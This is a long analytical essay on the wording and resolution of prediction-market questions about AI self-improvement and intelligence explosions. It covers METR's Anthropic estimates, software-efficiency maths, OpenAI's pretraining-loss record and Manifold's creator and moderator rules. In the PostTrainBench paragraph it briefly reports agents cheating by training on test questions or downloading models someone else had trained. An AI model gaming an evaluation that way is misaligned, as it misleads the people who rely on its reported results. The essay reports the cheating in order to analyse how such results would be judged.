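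A question could instead resolve on how much of the speedup in research is due to AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It examined data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

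AI can supply 80% of an increase in research pace without doing 80% of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, the extra AI help contributed 0.8, or 40% of the new pace. METR's estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. If the 80% applied throughout that range, the extra help would account for 7% to 52% of the new pace. This calculation leaves out the AI help already included in the old pace. A resolver outside the company would struggle to check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

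*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as AI help that is as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster, with an AI running budget equal to total salaries. This avoids dividing credit between people and AI. Research as a whole would speed up by less, because experiments also need computing power. If progress grew with the square root of labour while compute stayed the same, five times the labour would make progress only about 2.2 times as fast. The definition is clear, but the resolver would have to estimate how much the company would have achieved with faster employees.

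### AI outperforms human researchers

ahalekelly's Manifold question, *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?*, compares an AI with the average human researcher who doesn't use AI. The AI must be capable of everything a current researcher does, including having ideas, brainstorming with coworkers, reviewing code and writing papers. It can do all this in just one field, such as interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

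Traders objected to the list of duties. One called the brainstorming requirement pointless and proposed judging the AI by its output. If somebody asked for a better AI algorithm, and the system thought for a while and delivered working code and a paper that beat the state of the art, the trader would "definitely" call it better than humans at AI research. It still wouldn't satisfy the criteria. Another trader, Noa Nabeshima, asked whether a specialised model that improved language models faster than people can would be enough. ahalekelly replied by repeating the list, which suggests it wouldn't. Another Manifold commenter had sold their positions and stopped betting because the criteria were subjective.

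The complaints are fair, because the criteria combine two tests without ranking them. An AI might be able to do everything on the list but do some of it worse than the average researcher, or it might be far better than the average researcher at most of the list but unable to do one item. ahalekelly also describes the question as basically equivalent to asking when text-based AGI will arrive, but a system that can only do interpretability research could resolve it YES.

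Researchers who work without AI, whom the comparison requires, are also getting harder to find. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth a day. To run the trial, a company would have to persuade researchers to give up their usual tools for weeks, or recruit people who had never used them and might not be typical.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, by which it means a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. This doesn't satisfy ahalekelly's criteria, because people still define the tasks. Benchmark results don't show that the criteria are met either. Anthropic reports that models went from about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later, but that benchmark tests whether models can rerun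 the code behind published papers, not whether they can meet the separate requirement of coming up with the idea for a paper.

On 25 March 2026 the question had 44 traders, who put the chance of YES at 60% before 2030, 69% before 2035, 84% before 2040 and 85% before 2050. Taken literally, these prices imply a 9% chance that it happens in 2030–2034, 15% in 2035–2039 and 1% in 2040–2049. The most likely explanation for this uneven pattern is thin trading on the separate deadlines, as in Zinner's market.

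### The AI-built model beats the human-built one

*When will self-improving AI outperform human-developed AI?* compares self-improving AI with human-developed AI, which by Thickstun's account has been disappearing for years. A Claude model whose code was mostly written by earlier Claude models, with people directing the research, fits either description. If it beat every rival, resolvers could disagree about whether to credit self-improving AI or Anthropic's staff.

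A fair comparison would require a second team to train a model without AI help. For a leading model, that could mean spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a product the company expected to be worse.

PostTrainBench is a smaller, affordable comparison that tests whether agents can improve small models with public weights. When hashcollision wrote, the agents made progress but remained far below strong human baselines. Some cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a model someone else had already trained, so a resolver would need to check the training data and the origin of the weights as well as the final score. The reader who asked how anyone could test Claude's successors thought AI might well beat the human baseline on this benchmark by 2028.

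In AIDE², an agent rewritten by another AI has already beaten one that engineers spent two years tuning. That result could resolve a loosely worded question YES if "AI" includes the software around a model. It couldn't resolve a question about a newly trained model. OpenAI's ratio and Anthropic's 26% don't help with that question either, because neither compares two finished models.

### A prediction without a rule

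Manifold's *Major progress will be made on building AI systems* took its wording from one of Forbes columnist Rob Toews's ten AI predictions for 2025. The prediction is about AI that can build better AI on its own, but it requires only "major progress" towards such systems, so it could come true even if no AI has built a better one, with or without human help.

Toews's explanation makes the condition looser still. He expected more discussion, progress and startup activity, and said the most meaningful milestone would be a top AI conference accepting a paper written entirely by an AI agent. His main example was AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana that generates ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. A paper can be original and pass peer review without improving any AI system, so the milestone could be reached without satisfying any of the four rules.

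The question's creator promised to follow Toews's verdict in his review of the year, even if the creator and everyone else disagreed. The question had no definite condition for resolution, so traders had to estimate how generously Toews, a columnist, would grade his own prediction. On 13 September 2025, the question had 20 traders and a price of 74%. A single purchase of Ṁ500 had once moved the price from 71% to 80%.

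Anthropic's later figures suggest that a stricter rule could have produced a very different result for 2025. If Claude led less than 1% of the company's R&D in February 2026, it probably led very little in 2025. But Anthropic published that figure in September 2026, too late for a year-end review of 2025.

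## Questions that test for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion requires capability to rise very fast, so an AI can build a better successor without setting one off. Manifold users have tried two ways of testing for that speed. MalachiteEagle's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* lists examples of evidence and leaves the resolver to weigh them. Dulaman instead used numerical criteria in three questions that run until 1 January 2040, one each on gains from software, gains from hardware, and faster-than-exponential growth.

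### A list of examples

In the criteria on Manifold, MalachiteEagle defines an intelligence explosion as AI reaching AGI and entering a rapid cycle of recursive self-improvement. The cycle must take AI far beyond human level in most cognitive domains and profoundly affect society. The AI doesn't have to reach superintelligence by 2035, but it must clearly be on the way.

Every part of that definition has to hold, but some of the examples of evidence are much easier to meet. One is "clear reports of self-improvement", which count even if humans gave limited help. Weco's AIDE², the agent that rewrote another agent's code, would arguably fit.

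Another example is a series of models that each exceed the "collective intelligence" of the people and AI that produced them. No test measures the collective intelligence of a whole company and its agents. The criteria then restate the condition as exceeding the intelligence level of the contributors. If that means each contributor separately, it is easier to meet, because a model could outperform every individual researcher at OpenAI but not all of them working together.

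The remaining examples are a broad expert consensus that AI is at or near superintelligence, and unprecedented disruption of society by an AI at or beyond AGI. The question resolves NO without "consensus or compelling evidence", so a resolver who finds the evidence compelling could presumably answer YES while experts still disagree.

MalachiteEagle also ruled out an AI that briefly passes human level and then stalls, by requiring credible signs of sustained and accelerating returns. But an explosion still under way at the deadline counts too, and in its first months nobody could distinguish it from a leap that was about to stall.

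A list like this can cover an intelligence explosion that takes a form the question's creator didn't foresee, but two careful traders can agree on every fact and still expect different resolutions.

### A hundredfold gain in five years

Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* has two main conditions, which must both hold in the same five-year window. Better software must make AI use hardware at least 100 times as efficiently as it did at the start. By the later part of the window, AI must also do a large majority of the thinking in frontier AI research, with "≥50–80%" as a rough guide. On 7 February 2026, the question had seven traders and a price of 66%.

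A hundredfold gain over five years requires only a 2.5-fold gain each year (100^(1/5) ≈ 2.51). Software has probably been improving faster than that, so a gain of this size would not necessarily indicate an intelligence explosion.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They first put models and benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then described capability *C* with the equation

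*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the compute used in training, *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the software. To find *k*, they compared larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since each family shares a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better software was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

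At the ordinary trend of sixfold a year, AI becomes 100 times as efficient in about 2.6 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 6) and about 7,800 times as efficient in five (6⁵). The trend would therefore meet Dulaman's threshold more than two years before the deadline.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' full range is 1 to 50, mostly because *k* differs widely between the three families. LLaMA 2 implies about fourfold a year and LLaMA 3.1 about twentyfold, which the researchers find suspicious. When they tracked the models with the best software, which aren't always the most capable ones, their central estimate was ninefold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used the prices of running benchmarks to estimate only about threefold.

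| Gain in software efficiency per year | Gain in five years | Time to reach 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 6.6 years |
| 2.5-fold (Dulaman's threshold) | 100-fold | 5 years |
| 3-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 243-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | About 7,800-fold | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold (Ho and colleagues, best software) | About 59,000-fold | 2.1 years |

Dulaman's criteria also count improvements other than better training, such as inference methods and scaffolding. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the gain from training algorithms at about threefold a year. It also cites an informal estimate by Anthropic of another threefold from improvements made after pretraining, such as tool use and better prompting. Together they come to ninefold. A trader who doubts the hundredfold clause has to believe either that these estimates are all too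 high or that the trend is about to slow sharply.

By Ho and colleagues' equation, a hundredfold gain would add 0.168 × ln 100, or about 0.77 points, on their capability scale. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was 0.88 points, and the best models have been improving by about 0.55 points a year, partly because of bigger training runs. So the gain that Dulaman spreads over five years equals about 17 months of recent progress. The criteria require systems to be "vastly more capable" on the same budget, and a resolver could reasonably decide that 0.77 points isn't enough.

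A smaller problem is that the baseline is inconsistent. The main clause compares the end of a five-year window with its start, but the list of evidence mentions a hundredfold gain "relative to 2025-era baselines". Software that doubled in efficiency every year would gain only 32-fold in any five years, but by about 2032 it would be 100 times as efficient as in 2025.

### AI's share of the work and the cause of the gain

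If ordinary progress is enough to satisfy the hundredfold clause, the outcome depends on the other conditions. The share condition is ambiguous, because an AI that does 55% of the work meets the "rough guide" but hardly does "a large majority". The share also depends heavily on what the resolver counts, as the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show.

The cause of the progress matters even more, because under the criteria the question should resolve NO if it is unclear whether a feedback loop of AI improving software was a major driver. Even if AI did 80% of the research during a 7,800-fold gain, a resolver might conclude that human ideas and more hardware explained most of the gain.

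In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought divides such a loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Progress accelerates only if the links are together strong enough that each round adds more than the last, even with compute held fixed.

Davidson then applied this to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The first link looked much stronger than Davidson had thought, and the second only slightly stronger. This happened without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute. But a shortage of compute could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. The third link looked a bit stronger. Davidson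 concluded that it "could still go either way". METR had access to internal data that few resolvers will see. If its findings leave the strength of the loop this uncertain, there is a serious possibility that questions will resolve NO by default even if progress looks explosive.

*Hardware Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* applies the same threshold to effective compute per dollar or per joule from better or more plentiful chips, where it is much harder to reach. If chips doubled in performance per dollar every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law, the gain in five years would be 5.7-fold. A hundredfold gain in that time needs a doubling every nine months. AI must also do most of the thinking in at least one area of chip development or production, such as designing the chips or planning factories. The better chips must then help produce better AI, which speeds up the next round of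 chips. The question stood at 27% on 7 February 2026, with two traders.

Both questions can resolve NO even after an obvious intelligence explosion. Suppose software and hardware each became 90 times as efficient in five years. The combined gain would be 8,100-fold, but neither would reach 100-fold. Given the estimated rates for software, a more likely reason for both to resolve NO is that the causes would be impossible to separate. An AI might find a better algorithm, use it to design a better chip, and train its successor on that chip. The more tightly software and hardware reinforce each other, the harder it is to attribute the gain to either one, and both questions resolve NO when the attribution is unclear.

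### Faster than exponential

Dulaman's third question, *5-Year Superexponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?*, resolves yes only if doubling times shrink fairly smoothly for at least five consecutive years and AI largely drives the advances. An exponential curve fitted to the early part of the period must also underpredict the later part. On 15 December 2025 the question had one trader and stood at 48%.

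Suppose some measure of capability takes 12 months to double, then 9 months, then 6.75. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to

12 + 9 + 6.75 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months.

Under the formula, the first ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, take about 45 months, and infinitely many more follow in the next three months. Nothing real can double infinitely many times, so actual growth must depart from the formula before month 48.

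Dulaman's question requires 60 months of acceleration, so an explosion this fast would end too early to count, but a slower one could qualify. If the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling must take more than 80% as long as the one before for the acceleration to last beyond 60 months. At 90%, the series adds up to 120 months, and capability rises about 96-fold in the first 60. In the faster case, someone holding YES shares might argue that the period began one doubling earlier, when doubling took 16 months, which would extend the total from 48 to 64 months.

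According to the criteria, the shape of the curve matters because it determines whether a leader's relative advantage grows. Under exponential growth with a doubling time of 12 months, a company that starts a year ahead of its rival stays twice as capable. If both follow the accelerating curve above, the leader is about 2.7 times as capable after 24 months, 5.3 times after 36 months and 48 times after 45 months.

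To apply any of this, the resolver needs a measure on which doubling is meaningful. Ho and colleagues' capability scale isn't one, because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty score wouldn't change the fit, so only differences between scores matter. But they also offer a conversion from scores to the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. By this conversion, the recent gain of 0.55 points a year means that the tasks AI can complete become 7.6 times as long each year. A straight line on the capability scale therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length, and growth is faster than exponential only if the line keeps bending upwards.

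A one-time increase in the growth rate is much more common than continuing acceleration, but the two look almost the same over a short period. The table compares the accelerating curve with a one-time shift, in which capability doubles in the first 12 months and then every 7.9 months.

| Month | Doubling times keep shrinking | One shift to a steeper exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
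| 21 | 4-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 28 | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 36 | 28-fold | 17-fold |
| 42 | 150-fold | 28-fold |

The curves stay within about 10% of each other for more than two years. Measurements of AI capability aren't precise enough to detect a difference that small, particularly when new data points come only with new models.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well their method detects even a single change in the rate of progress. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling within two to three months, but when there was no acceleration, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. In the real data, it found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI links this to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

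Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. One curve was hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a fixed date. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, and their line was two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upwards continuously did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

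Separate shifts at different companies can also look like one continuing acceleration, as the blogger nostalgebraist argues in a comment on METR's Anthropic report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If the whole frontier had sped up both times, it would now be improving at four times its original pace, which it isn't. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. dprkay redrew METR's graph (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit the data well.

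### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that tested these wordings. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped AI companies would use pretraining loss as a common measure for safety standards.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 40%, its negative natural logarithm is 0.92. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a text, and lower is better.

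According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4's at about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

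In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in the record. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before then and by 0.156 per year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Getting from a loss of 0.76 to OpenAI's next range would take five or six months at the new rate, compared with around three years at the old one.

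The size of the change depends on the fit. METR's range is four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll. The data may also be unreliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. A passage with a total loss of 270 averages 0.90 per token over 300 tokens, but 1.00 over 270 longer ones. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden earlier progress and made the later fall look more abrupt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts this but accepts that it's possible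 because the test text is small.

Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human research and then used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but argues that any other explanation has to be more convincing.

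Measures of what finished models can do show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found none in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index. One reason is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, as Kaplan emphasises. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than for OpenAI's.

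### Applying the wordings to the record

Under MalachiteEagle's criteria, the mathematical results and the faster fall in loss might count as evidence. But the record doesn't show that AI has reached AGI or that it found the improvements. Ten months is also too short to establish sustained acceleration. Two resolvers could accept all the data and still disagree about whether an explosion "is taking place", though neither would have to decide before 2035.

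For Dulaman's software question, the sevenfold change can't be compared directly with the hundredfold threshold, because it is a ratio of two rates of decline in loss, not a gain in efficiency. To convert it, the resolver would need to know how much compute each model used, which Raschka notes is missing from OpenAI's chart. The bigger dispute would be over what caused the gains. If gw is right, they could help meet the hundredfold clause, but human research would have produced them. If nobody can tell whether gw is right, the question resolves NO by default. The record is even less useful for the hardware question, because it doesn't separate the effect of better chips from that of bigger budgets or better algorithms.

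On the superexponential question, a straight-line fall in loss implies faster-than-exponential growth in effective compute under standard scaling laws, even though two straight lines with one bend look like a one-time shift. Loss approaches a floor, so each equal step down takes a larger multiple of effective compute than the last. As an illustration, suppose the floor is 0.5 and the gap above it shrinks with the 0.1 power of effective compute. Cutting the gap from 0.30 to 0.25 takes 6.2 times the effective compute, cutting it to 0.20 takes another 9.3 times, and cutting it to 0.15 takes another 17.8 times. If loss falls by a steady 0.156 a year, each of these steps takes about four months, so effective compute grows by a larger multiple in each four-month period.

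Dulaman allows any "reasonable scalar measure" of capability. A resolver who converted loss into effective compute might see superexponential growth since February 2026, while one who used the Epoch Capabilities Index would see no new acceleration that year. The loss trend also can't continue for the required five years. A model that started at a loss of 0.76 and improved by 0.156 a year would reach zero, or perfect prediction, in just under five years, and the lowest achievable loss is above zero.

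## When the question's author decides the outcome

On Manifold, the person who writes a question normally decides its outcome, so Dulaman would normally choose the measure of capability and MalachiteEagle would decide which evidence is compelling. In its FAQ, Manifold tells creators they are free to use their own judgement. This lets people bet on matters with no objective answer, such as whether the creator will enjoy something.

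### From the wording to the payout

Creators can change their criteria after people have started betting. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, they should clarify criteria that turn out to be too vague or that events have made unworkable, and they shouldn't exploit loopholes in their own markets. Many clarifications begin as replies in the comments, where people who arrive later can miss them. By February 2025 the site had an AI tool that added dated summaries of these replies to the criteria, as in Manifold's *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update*. The dates show which wording each trader was betting on, but the notes added to the GPT-5 question are undated.

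Creators can also bet on their own questions. Grugett, a co-founder of Manifold, recalls that in the early days everyone but the blogger Scott Alexander thought it was crazy to let one person create a market, trade in it and then resolve it. Grugett says some users act in bad faith but the system largely works, because traders who dislike a resolution can stop betting in that person's markets. This is a reasonable check on someone who resolves a question every week, but a weak one on someone whose only question ends in 2040, because traders see how that person judges only after the bets are settled.

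Manifold is stricter about questions that only the creator and their friends can answer, such as whether the creator will go on a date. These count towards the site's competitive leagues only if the creator does not trade on them and can give concrete evidence. A question about self-improvement can depend just as much on the creator, but the creator can bet on it freely because the evidence is supposed to be public.

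The creator resolves the question to YES, NO or a percentage. If it resolves at 30%, a YES share pays Ṁ0.30 and a NO share pays Ṁ0.70. Creators could once also choose N/A, which cancels the question. In 2024 Manifold announced that it would remove this option in most cases, because some traders were cashing out profits that a later N/A would reverse. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one creator objected that they had already promised traders an N/A on questions like "If I read this book, will I like it?", in case they never read the book. The GPT-5 question also depends on a condition, that GPT-5 is a big enough advance. If its creator decides that the condition has failed, only a moderator or staff member can cancel the question.

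Moderators can also step in when a creator is absent or gets the answer wrong. Manifold has undated instructions for what they should do.

| Situation | What moderators do |
|---|---|
| The answer is obvious and the creator is inactive | Resolve the question |
| The answer is obvious and the creator is active | Ask the creator to resolve it, and do it themselves if there is no reply after a day |
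| The criteria seem to be met, but it is unclear how to read them | Try to reach the creator, for a couple of months if necessary; otherwise three moderators must agree unanimously, or the question ends N/A |
| Everyone agrees that the creator's resolution is wrong | Correct it and warn the creator |
| The resolution is defensible, "even if poorly" | Suggest a change, but let it stand |
| The creator gains a lot from an ambiguous resolution | Give a warning the first time, unless it is obviously fraud; after that, cancel or correct the resolution and report the creator |

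Moderators can also ban a user from creating, editing and resolving markets, according to Manifold's *Mod Powers*.

These rules protect traders from fraud much better than from unusual interpretations, and most disputes about recursive self-improvement would be over interpretation. If a creator resolved a question YES because hyperagents had become better at improving other agents, many traders would disagree, but the resolution would stand because it would be defensible.

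Creators don't decide the outcome of every question. Zinner wrote the question about three improvement cycles, but Manifold manages and resolves it, according to a notice on the question.

### If the creator leaves

Dulaman's three questions run until 2040, and their creator might lose interest in Manifold long before then. Deleting an account doesn't delete its markets, so people could go on trading with nobody in charge. Moderators consider a creator inactive after two weeks without a bet, a comment or a new market. One moderator can then resolve a question with an obvious answer. If the answer isn't obvious, three moderators must agree on it, or the question resolves N/A.

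A creator's departure matters less if they wrote down more about how to resolve the question. Dulaman's software question resolves NO if it is unclear whether AI drove the gains, so three moderators who disagreed about the cause might still agree that it was unclear and choose NO. MalachiteEagle's question similarly resolves NO without consensus or compelling evidence. But tailcalled excluded some systems based on an intuition that the written conditions don't capture, so moderators would have only those conditions and a few comments to go on.

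### The dispute over the GPT-5 question

NathanHelmBurger, who created the GPT-5 question, also bet on it. The creator added a note to the criteria that apparently allowed systems other than GPT-5 to count. A trader called Gen objected on Manifold that the note broadened a question that had been "hyper-specific", and that this favoured a creator who held 98% of about 18,200 YES shares. Another trader, TylerColeman, agreed that other AIs should have a separate market if they were crucial to the question.

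If those figures are right, the creator held about 17,800 YES shares. If the note had raised the chance of YES by 10 percentage points, those shares would have gained about Ṁ1,780 in expected value, and each NO share would have lost Ṁ0.10.

The creator called the objection fair, promised to remove the note and make a separate market, and asked whether anything else needed changing. The reply was "I'm satisfied, thanks." No moderator took part, and the rules might not have helped Gen anyway, since creators are allowed to edit their questions and moderators mostly oversee how questions resolve.

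In another exchange, the same creator acted against their own interest. When Noa Nabeshima asked about computing power, the creator first answered that a step should use less compute than ordinary training would need for the same gain. Nabeshima kept asking, and the creator, who was betting on YES, settled on the 3% limit, the strictest Nabeshima had suggested. The limit made the question clearer, but it hurt anyone who had bought YES expecting a looser test.

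Both exchanges ended well because traders spoke up and the creator listened. But by April 2025, a trader on Manifold had asked whether o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released before GPT-5, was capable of recursive self-improvement, and nobody had replied.

As the market grew, the creator offered to let a third party decide the outcome, with the details to be arranged closer to the closing date. Choosing an arbiter that late is a problem because most of the evidence is in and both sides can guess how each candidate would rule. A creator with a large holding can then come close to deciding the outcome by choosing the arbiter. Naming the arbiter at the start would have avoided this.

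OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to the model profile *GPT-5*. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* resolved NO the next day. The outcome depended only on whether OpenAI called GPT-5 AGI on release, and was NO if it didn't. The self-improvement question was supposed to close "as soon as the question can be evaluated", which sets no deadline. The latest known copy of the question on Manifold, from 7 February 2026, shows it still open, with the arbiter's details still to be arranged. It is unclear whether anyone has resolved it since.

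Whoever resolves the question must first decide whether GPT-5 was as big an advance on GPT-4 as GPT-4 was on GPT-3. Epoch AI found dramatic gains in both steps. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes progress that year, including GPT-5, as somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. The two findings are compatible, because a series of smaller models can add up to a large total gain. The question's creator confused matters by commenting that a similar-sized advance was their own assumption and "isn't part of the resolution criteria", although the criteria begin with it. A disappointing GPT-5 points to NO if the resolver follows the comment, but could mean N/A if they follow the criteria.

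The wording best supports NO. Self-improvement counts only if somebody can clearly demonstrate it within the 3% limit, so without a demonstration by the closing date, the literal answer is NO. But in *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?* the creator accepted that the question might have to resolve N/A if nobody could determine the answer, and some traders may have relied on that. The creator could also resolve it YES based on a disputed demonstration. If they still held most of the YES shares, that resolution would be profitable and ambiguous, and under the moderators' instructions a first offence of that kind normally brings only a warning.

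### When a written rule misses the event

Even careful rules that don't rely on the creator's judgement can fail to cover the event they are about. Kalshi once offered a market on whether student loan debt would be forgiven. The rules defined broad-based relief in detail and required it to come through a law or an executive order. The relief came another way, so traders who had predicted it correctly lost real money, according to a commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*.

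A rule can also rely on a source that turns out to be wrong. Polymarket asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad and used maps by the Institute for the Study of War to decide. A few hours before the resolution, a map wrongly showed the town as captured. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Polymarket resolved the market YES, the Russian advance then disappeared from the map, and the institute said the advance had been added without approval and fired a staff member. A judge asked to decide whether Russia had captured the town could have waited a day and answered NO.

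Judgement could be just as useful for self-improvement questions. Zinner's criteria don't clearly exclude an agent that raises its score only by using more computing power, but a judge who followed the intent behind them could exclude it.

Adding more rules also has drawbacks. The commenter who described the student loan market argues that more detailed criteria are more likely to differ from the question people care about. Long criteria also take time to write and read. Grugett counts more than 130,000 user-created markets on Manifold, over 1,000 of them about AI safety, and many would probably not exist if each had needed a page of definitions.

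### Forecasting the judge

*Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* mainly argues that when the facts don't settle a question, traders are betting on how the resolver will decide. Its example is a Manifold market about an annual event on the forum LessWrong, in which someone might press a red button that takes down the site's homepage. The market asked what percentage of the day would pass before that happened. The homepage went down after a couple of hours, while the market was still at around 20%, so betting it down to 10% looked like an easy profit. Then it emerged that a bug had let an unauthorised user press the button, and the market's creator decided that this didn't count. The price rose to about 30% and kept climbing. The creator eventually cancelled the market, which creators could still do at the time.

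The organiser may well have followed the question's intent, but a trader who knew exactly what had happened to the website could still lose to one who knew the organiser.

A formula shows how much the judge can matter. Let *q* be the chance that the event happens, *s* the chance that the resolver answers YES if it does, and *f* the chance that the resolver answers YES if it doesn't. The chance of a YES resolution is then

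*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that GPT-5 can improve itself recursively. A strict resolver might recognise 60% of real cases and wrongly accept 5% of false ones, so the fair price would be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16%. With a generous resolver who recognises 90% and wrongly accepts 15%, the fair price would be 30%, nearly double, although the trader's opinion of GPT-5 is the same. The real question was priced at 16% in February 2026, but nobody can infer what traders thought of GPT-5 from that price without also knowing how they expected the question's creator to judge it.

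Traders can reduce this uncertainty by asking the creator about hypothetical cases, as Nabeshima did. One trader who commented on the post finds this more profitable than trying to guess what the resolver is thinking. Another pointed out that a public answer helps everyone, so a trader can gain more by guessing it correctly in private. This gives traders who want to profit from the ambiguity a reason not to ask.

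If the creator owns shares, traders also have to allow for bias, which they can't always tell from knowledge. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a market whose creator, Quinesweeper, placed larger and larger bets on YES. Some traders suspected insider trading. Others noticed that it was Quinesweeper's first market and feared a plan to buy up YES shares and resolve the market YES regardless of what happened. Manifold's team promised to correct a false resolution. The promise was credible because a false YES would have been easy to recognise, but it wouldn't be easy to recognise on most of the self-improvement questions. A creator who doesn't bet has less reason to cheat, though traders still have to guess how the creator will read the criteria.

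### Other judges

A question can name an outside judge. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put the chance above 16%, and Paul Christiano, who put it below 8%. The question resolves YES if either of them acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Choosing judges from both sides is a good idea, since an admission by the more skeptical one would be hard to dispute. But requiring only one of them to agree makes a mistaken YES more likely. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting a result, the chance of a mistaken YES would be 9.75%, compared with 0.25% if both had to agree. Requiring both, though, would let either of them block a correct YES by staying silent.

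Outside judges have usually not agreed to judge the question. They can lose interest, change their minds or die before 2040. They can also have a stake in the outcome, as Toews did in the question about Forbes's predictions, which relied on him to grade his own forecast.

A panel of experts depends less on any one person. If three members each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Most of that advantage disappears if they misread the criteria in the same way, because their errors are no longer independent. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers, was set up to judge questions that forecasting sites couldn't easily settle themselves. The council promised on its request form to answer within a week whether it would take on a question, so it could decline and leave the site without a judge. A council for a question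 that ends in 2040 would also need a way to replace its members.

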